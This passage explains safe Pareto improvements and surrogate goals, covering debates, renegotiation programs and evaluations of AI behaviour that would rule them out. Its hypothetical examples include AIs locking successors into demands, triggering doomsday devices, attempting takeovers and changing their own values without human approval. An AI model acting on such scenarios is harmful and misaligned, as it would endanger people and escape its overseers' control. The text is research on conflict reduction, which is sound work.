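The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the caravan doesn't need a contract with the bandits. It can commit on its own to treating toy guns exactly like real ones. Anyone hit by a foam dart lies down and plays dead until the robbery is over, and the caravan is as likely to resist toy guns as real ones. The bandits might as well bring toy guns, and if they bring real ones, the caravan is no worse off.

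Kovařík answered that the caravan would then have an incentive to make itself resist more. Shah replied that the point is to commit not to do that. He compared it to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects you not to take a second box containing a smaller sum. Once the money is in place, taking both boxes pays more, but people disposed to take both find the closed box empty, so an agent that can bind itself in advance should do so.

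They had different commitments in mind. Kovařík was thinking of a caravan that promises to answer an unarmed demand the same way it would answer an armed one. This promise does not fix the answer, so the merchant can choose "resist" in both cases, keep the promise and collect 9.

Shah's caravan works out the best policy for a world in which all demands are armed, then follows it even when the bandits come unarmed. In the armed world, giving in yields 3 and resisting yields −2, so the caravan gives in. It must then also give in to unarmed bandits, for payoffs of (4, 4). This removes the incentive to become tougher, because the caravan can get the 9 only by following a policy that would have scored 5 points less in the armed world. Shah concluded that bandits should give up their weapons only in exchange for this stronger commitment.

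Kovařík agreed with all of this. Kovařík and Shah had already agreed that SPIs work in some settings and fail in others, though Shah would not call that an objection. Kovařík still doubted whether anyone can make the stronger commitment. Once SPIs are in use, a world with only armed demands would have had a very different history, and it may not be clear who "you" would be in that world.

In the population version, Shah argued that a caravan known for honouring the SPI would face toy guns while its rivals faced real ones, so it would outcompete them. Kovařík thought that bandits could see whether a caravan accepted the SPI, but not whether it would have resisted if nobody had invented SPIs. The same doubt applies to the revealed defaults that Sauerberg and Oesterheld rely on.

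Both men found the stronger commitment more plausible for an AI system with a decisive advantage over all its rivals, which was closer to the case Shah had in mind. They also agreed that such a system might discover SPIs without help, which makes studying that case now less valuable.

### Threats that become cheaper to make

Toy guns may also be cheaper than real ones, in which case the caravan's commitment could attract more robberies. Baumann had discussed this problem in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which calls a change of goals threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. The merchant's switch to resistance is threatener-hostile because it lowers the bandits' payoff from 3 to −1.

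Baumann preferred neutral changes partly because hostile ones invite punishment. That punishment would fall on Alice's original goal, since she does not yet care about platinum spheres when she decides on the change. Friendly changes are also undesirable because they encourage extortion, which usually destroys value overall. But neutrality is hard to maintain, since advances in mining might make a platinum sphere easy to produce, or other uses for platinum might make it hard. Baumann suggested a rule that selects a different surrogate goal for each set of circumstances, so that threatening the surrogate stays about as easy as threatening the original.

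In Kovařík's story of the fairy, the SPI is neutral by definition, because everyone keeps the same policy. If policies change, he suggests side payments to the party that loses, but leaves the details open. In the caravan game, the merchant could hand over anything between 4 and 6 of the 9, and both sides would do at least as well as in the default. They would then have to bargain over the size of the payment.

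Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a threatener may have private information about how hard each threat would be to carry out. Alice may then think the surrogate goal is the easier target while Bob, the threatener, still prefers to threaten her life. Alice can make the surrogate goal more attractive to threaten, but this weakens her bargaining position.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this trade-off. Let θ_O be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θ_S the payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. Only the threatener knows these numbers, and it threatens the surrogate whenever θ_S > θ_O. If a threat would cost the target T and the threatener carries it out with probability p, the surrogate goal saves the target

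p · T · P(θ_S > θ_O)

on average. But a threatener who loses less by carrying out a threat can hold out for more. Baumann estimates the extra concession with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from a deal. The target's expected loss is

(α/2) · E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)],

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is.

In his example, both payoffs follow normal distributions with variance 1, and the mean of θ_S is higher by μ. With μ = 0, the surrogate attracts half of all threats and the target loses about 0.28α in bargaining power. With μ = 2, it attracts 92% of them and the target loses about 1.03α. No choice of μ gives a high chance of deflecting threats with a negligible loss, though the loss may be worth accepting if T is very large. The threatener asks for more only because its alternative to a deal has improved,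 and nobody in this model adopts a tougher policy because of SPIs.

### Two tests for an agent's demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk returned to the problem in its 2026 research agenda and compared it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. An SPI may leave everyone's demands unchanged, but agents who expect an SPI may have raised theirs beforehand. Counterparts who foresee this will take part only if their participation does not encourage higher demands. The agenda offers two provisional ways to make that condition precise.

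An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting its demands, that its counterpart would not take part.

An agent can pass the participation test but fail the foreknowledge test. The agenda's example is an agent that demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the counterpart would refuse. If the counterpart insists on 50%, the two demands are incompatible, and if it has also refused the SPI, the parties suffer the full harm of conflict. With foreknowledge, the agent would have demanded 50% and avoided the conflict.

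Kovařík's merchant is in the same position. The caravan passes the participation test because it resists whether or not the bandits use the SPI. It fails the foreknowledge test because it would have given in had the merchant known that the bandits would insist on weapons. The bandits end up 4 points below their default even though the caravan never penalises them for using the SPI.

Participation independence therefore addresses only the worry that a counterpart will push harder because one has agreed to an SPI. Kovařík worries mainly about agents that became tougher in advance, and foreknowledge independence is the relevant condition for that. The agenda cites his objection, Oesterheld's remark about the next 20 years and Baumann's threatener-neutrality as precursors of this condition. Foreknowledge independence is close to Shah's stronger commitment but easier to specify, because one need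 only ask what the agent would have done if this particular counterpart had refused, not how history would have gone without SPIs. The phrase "before setting them" may still cover many years, if an AI system's demands depend on how its developers trained it years earlier.

Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. The case for participation independence is simple, because a counterpart who joins faces the same demands as one who refuses. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that the exact argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that an AI that satisfies this condition does not raise its demands in the hope that other AIs will use an SPI, so if they refuse, the attempt has not made conflict with them more likely.

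On the other side, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* proves that participation independence is enough when all parties commit simultaneously, given certain assumptions about beliefs. The caravan game fits this result, because bandits who cannot influence the merchant's choice prefer −1 to −2 and join. Bandits who can commit first do better by refusing, so foreknowledge independence probably matters more when one party can move before the other sets its demands.

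If the condition is necessary, the order of decisions matters. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about the threats it will face, so it has no reason to inflate its demands. But an agent that sets its demands before adopting the surrogate goal has nothing to lose from a surrogate threat when it sets them.

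## How the Center on Long-Term Risk rebuilt the idea on conditional commitments

An SPI always does at least as well as the default, but principals can also give instructions other than the default or an improved version of it. Oesterheld raised this problem himself in the essay *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. For instance, Aliceland's parliament could bind its commission to demand the desert with an army whatever happens, and make sure Bobbesia knows. If Bobbesia backs down, Aliceland gets 2 without any SPI. The 2022 theorem compares the transformed game only with delegates who play the original game as they see fit, so it gives Aliceland no reason to prefer the SPI to this commitment.

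The conditional instructions from the Demand Game help only partly. If Bobbesia has already submitted them, Aliceland's commitment leads to war. But this leaves open why Bobbesia would submit them, and why Aliceland should expect it to.

One solution Oesterheld considers is "decision factorization", in which a party first decides whether to adopt a surrogate goal and only then whether to make other commitments. Aliceland would first decide whether to make its later choices, tough or not, with the SPI in place or without it, rather than choosing between the SPI and the tough commitment. It will always prefer to have the SPI in place only if the SPI improves on whatever it might choose later. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests using a change that is an SPI relative to any set of starting strategies.

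### Changing programs instead of games

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé tried to find such a change in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. As in program equilibrium, the parties submit programs that can read one another. Write p for the pair of programs and U(p) for the resulting payoffs in the real game. An SPI is a pair of functions f, one for each party's program, such that

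U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for both parties and for every pair p,

with at least one party doing strictly better for some p.

The 2022 definition is almost a special case, in which a "program" consists of the true game together with the delegates' way of playing any game, and f replaces the true game with a different one. In the later version, the new program contains the original and runs it to determine what the original would have done, so nobody plays a second game. The code itself therefore specifies how new behaviour corresponds to old, and the parties need no theory of how delegates react to invented payoffs or new labels.

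DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé let the principals estimate probabilities, unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer. Each principal has beliefs about the other's program, which may be wrong, and submits the program that does best according to those beliefs.

Wrong beliefs can cause conflict even between programs that read each other perfectly. In the paper's Scheduling Game, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Suppose each principal expects the other's program to yield to a program that always chooses the same slot. Each principal then submits a program that always chooses his or her own favourite slot, and they never meet.

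The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar case in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each AI could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but a counterpart that saw this promise could exploit it by demanding more.

### A renegotiation program, line by line

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé build their SPIs from renegotiation programs, which bargain as before but propose a less harmful outcome if bargaining fails. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AIs, A and B, negotiate over which values to give a successor. By default, A's program demands a 50% share whatever happens. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off.

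Now each AI puts its default program inside a renegotiation program. Both programs name the same fallback, in which the two AIs each attempt a takeover but nobody uses a doomsday device. Each program then runs as follows:

1. Read the counterpart's program and check whether it is also a renegotiation program. Here both are.
2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other. The demands of 50% and 80% clash, and B triggers the device.
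3. Look up the fallback for that outcome and compare it with the counterpart's fallback. Here they match.
4. If they match, carry out one's own part of the fallback. Both AIs attempt a takeover without the device.
5. If they do not match, carry out one's own part of the default outcome. B triggers the device.
6. If the counterpart is not a renegotiation program, run the default program against it. A demands 50%, as it would have done anyway.

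A fallback must be at least as good for both parties as the outcome it replaces. The AIs can still fight under it, as they do in this example. A gentler option is to simulate the war and honour the result. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé mention a lottery that gives each side a disputed territory with a probability equal to its chance of winning a war.

This is an SPI whatever the default programs are, because line 2 computes the outcome they would have produced and line 4 replaces it only with something at least as good for both parties. The demands stay at 50% and 80% because line 2 runs the two defaults against each other without using the fallbacks. For the same reason, and because the parties choose their programs independently, the scheme satisfies participation independence.

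Both parties gain if both adopt renegotiation programs, but each must also have its own reason to adopt one. If B's program does not renegotiate, or names a different fallback, A's program acts as its default would have. If the fallbacks match, A does at least as well as it would have under its default. A therefore does no worse by adopting a renegotiation program, provided that neither party's program treats the other's differently just because the other's renegotiates. Under that condition, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that each party weakly prefers some renegotiation program to any program that doesn't renegotiate.

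"Weakly" allows for ties, which occur whenever a party is sure that the fallbacks will never match. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé assume that parties break ties in favour of renegotiating. That seems reasonable if writing and checking renegotiation programs takes no resources, but using even a small amount would be enough to reverse the choice.

### Agreeing on a fallback

Line 3 brings back some of the original bargaining problem. If A proposes an even split as the fallback and B proposes 80–20, the device goes off because the proposals do not match, even though both are far better than doomsday. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem in 2022.

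They suggested that a party could accept whatever SPI the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. Accepting can benefit the party, since if two countries would otherwise fight over the desert, even the worst peaceful division gives a country 0 instead of −3. But the compliant party may leave most of the gains from avoiding conflict to the other side, and the suggestion does not help if both parties would rather demand than comply.

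Sauerberg and Oesterheld have since tested how hard the selection problem is. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, and treated the choice of an SPI as a bargaining problem in which the parties play the original game if they disagree. SPIs that change the delegates' goals, as in the Demand Game, tended to produce easier bargaining problems than the slips-of-paper schemes. Side payments made those schemes work in many more games but also made agreeing on one harder, because each party could gain directly at the other's expense.

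DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé reduce the problem by having each program offer a set of acceptable fallbacks. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that neither party can improve on without making the other worse off. The parties must use the same rule, but they have little reason to disagree over which one, since each can adjust its set to get the same results under a different rule.

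In the Scheduling Game, the first party might accept slot 1 and anything that is no better than slot 1 for either party. The second might do the same with slot 2. Both then accept slot 3, so they meet in that slot and get a payoff of 1 each instead of not meeting at all. Accepting this modest fallback does not stop the first party from getting its favourite outcome, because if the second party had also been willing to accept slot 1, they would have met in slot 1 and the first party would have got 3.

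The payoffs of slot 3 are the game's Pareto meet minimum. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one party better off without making the other worse off. If E is the set of efficient outcomes, the Pareto meet minimum for party i is

min uᵢ(a), taken over all a in E,

which is its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. In the Scheduling Game, that is 1 for each party, the same as it would get by giving in and accepting the other's favourite slot.

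A more generous fallback would give the second party a reason to hold out. Suppose the first party were also willing to settle a clash by tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each on average. A second party that would otherwise have accepted slot 1, for a payoff of 1, does better by refusing it and waiting for the coin toss. If the fallback is slot 3, the second party gets 1 whether it gives in or holds out, so it gains nothing by holding out.

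The main theorem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* builds on this reasoning. Under certain assumptions about beliefs, if some party would end up below its Pareto meet minimum, each party weakly prefers to add these modest fallbacks to its set. Once they all do, no party ends up below its minimum. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that in games where the parties' interests partly conflict, there are always beliefs under which they do no better than the minimum.

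The protection this offers depends on the game. In the Demand Game, an invasion (5, −5) counts as efficient because the invader cannot get 5 any other way. Each country's Pareto meet minimum is therefore −5, which is worse than war, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. If invasions were impossible, the minimum would be 0, which is 3 points better than war. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the bound as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. This is valuable when the alternative is a doomsday device, but much less so when full concession is itself a catastrophe.

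### What the parties must now believe

The new approach needs no assumption about how delegates play to show that everyone gains if everyone takes part, but it does need assumptions to show that each party would choose to take part.

The assumptions that are hardest to defend concern punishment. Each party must be certain that a program that never renegotiates will treat that party's renegotiation program just as it would have treated the party's default program. When the parties offer sets, each must also be certain that, if it adds a modest fallback, the other will change its own set only by adding fallbacks of the same kind. The Center on Long-Term Risk defends beliefs like these by arguing that a party can offer the fallback only to counterparts that do not bargain harder against users of SPIs. A counterpart that did bargain harder would then lose the fallback, which was its reason for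 doing so.

This argument is less convincing when the counterpart has opted out, since that counterpart has no fallback to lose. B could run an ordinary program that demands 80% from most AIs but 90% from any AI with a renegotiation program. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes this possibility seriously because agents that fear exploitation may avoid relying on detailed information about their counterparts and base their demands on crude facts, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all.

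If A thinks such punishment is unlikely but possible, renegotiation benefits A on average only if gG > εL, where ε is the probability of punishment, L is the loss from it, g is the probability that the fallback prevents a conflict, and G is the gain if it does. This condition is often easy to satisfy when G is the difference between doomsday and survival. But A again has to estimate probabilities, which the original theory allowed it to avoid.

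Algorithm 2, the version of the program that offers sets, also has a flaw under the second belief. A party can make its set depend on the counterpart's program, so it can limit the modest fallback to cases where it would otherwise do worse. But it makes this offer to every counterpart running the same type of program, however aggressively that program renegotiates.

In the Scheduling Game, a second party that would have accepted slot 1 can remove it from its set and insist on slot 2. At worst, the second party gets 1 from the fallback, the same as from slot 1, and at best the first party gives in. This may reduce the first party's payoff from 3 to 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits Lukas Finnveden with this point. It says that making the offer conditional seems straightforward, but that it still needs to check the formal details.

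A conditional offer would rely more heavily on another assumption, that each party can verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances. To withhold the fallback from a counterpart that has become more aggressive, a program must be able to determine what that counterpart would have demanded otherwise. This is easy in a program game, because each party can check whether the other's source code follows a given template. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé acknowledge that this is an idealisation. They offer real-world comparisons with blockchain contracts and with climate bills that bind a country only if other countries pass bills with suitable terms, but both are far simpler than an AI system's bargaining policy.

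Surrogate goals may be easier to verify, because if an AI has one and has full authority to bargain, its counterparts might need to check only that the goal is real. The AI does not have to change its preferences in general, as long as it responds to surrogate threats in the right way. The Center calls a policy "concession-equivalent" if the AI is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible ordinary threat that would be equally bad for the threatener or very slightly worse.

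A larger difference in cost can compensate a threatener who doubts the promise. For example, the AI could respond to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat to spend $105 on hostile advertising. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that making the AI less willing to give in to ordinary threats would also steer threateners towards the surrogate. But if a threatener ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, the AI then bargains differently from how its principal wanted.

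DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's results also assume that the AIs commit simultaneously, but in reality one might commit first to influence the other's choice. Advanced AIs might even respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a counterpart's commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument does not need simultaneous commitment, but it has not yet checked this precisely.

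These uncertainties affect when an AI should commit. If moving second weakens the other side's reasons to accept an SPI, waiting too long could rule one out.

### Plans for AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without outside help. Its 2026 agenda focuses on mistakes that could prevent this, which it calls lock-out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could avoid this by allowing surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

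As one part of its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk tests current models for behaviour that would rule out SPIs. It checks whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, fail to suggest an SPI where one clearly fits, misjudge whether an arrangement is an SPI after reading the definition, or treat disputed questions in SPI theory as settled. It plans to begin with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. It limits the tests to unambiguous mistakes, partly because training models to be warier of commitments in general could also delay the commitments that SPIs require.

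In the conceptual part of the agenda, the Center studies the assumptions about beliefs, timing and verification, and will argue that AI companies should keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort. In a third part, it is preparing to hand some of the research to AI. In April 2026, the Center found models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial context. It is building a benchmark to track which research tasks models can do, such as finding errors in proofs or telling important objections from superficial ones.

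The Center on Long-Term Risk said in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that it had posted a brief report on its first model tests, written about the underlying game theory and begun work on the benchmark. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes a workflow for the tests and roughly outlines which behaviours count as unambiguously bad. The main constraint is staff. When the Center announced a training course on SPIs in 2026, it estimated that the whole field had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers.

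Researchers have also kept developing the original approach. In November 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld proposed that players sell an outsider a security that pays out if they reach a bad outcome. In one version of Chicken, the players' payoffs add up to −18 if both Dare and to 6 otherwise. The players write their moves on slips of paper and agree in advance that, if both slips show "Dare", they will choose an outcome worth 6 in total and pay the outsider 24, which leaves them with the same losses as if both had actually Dared.

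If each player Dares with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the security is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a point. The players split the price and keep it whatever happens. Only the outsider has to estimate the chance of a clash, but the players still have to assume that they will Dare exactly as often as they would have in the original game.
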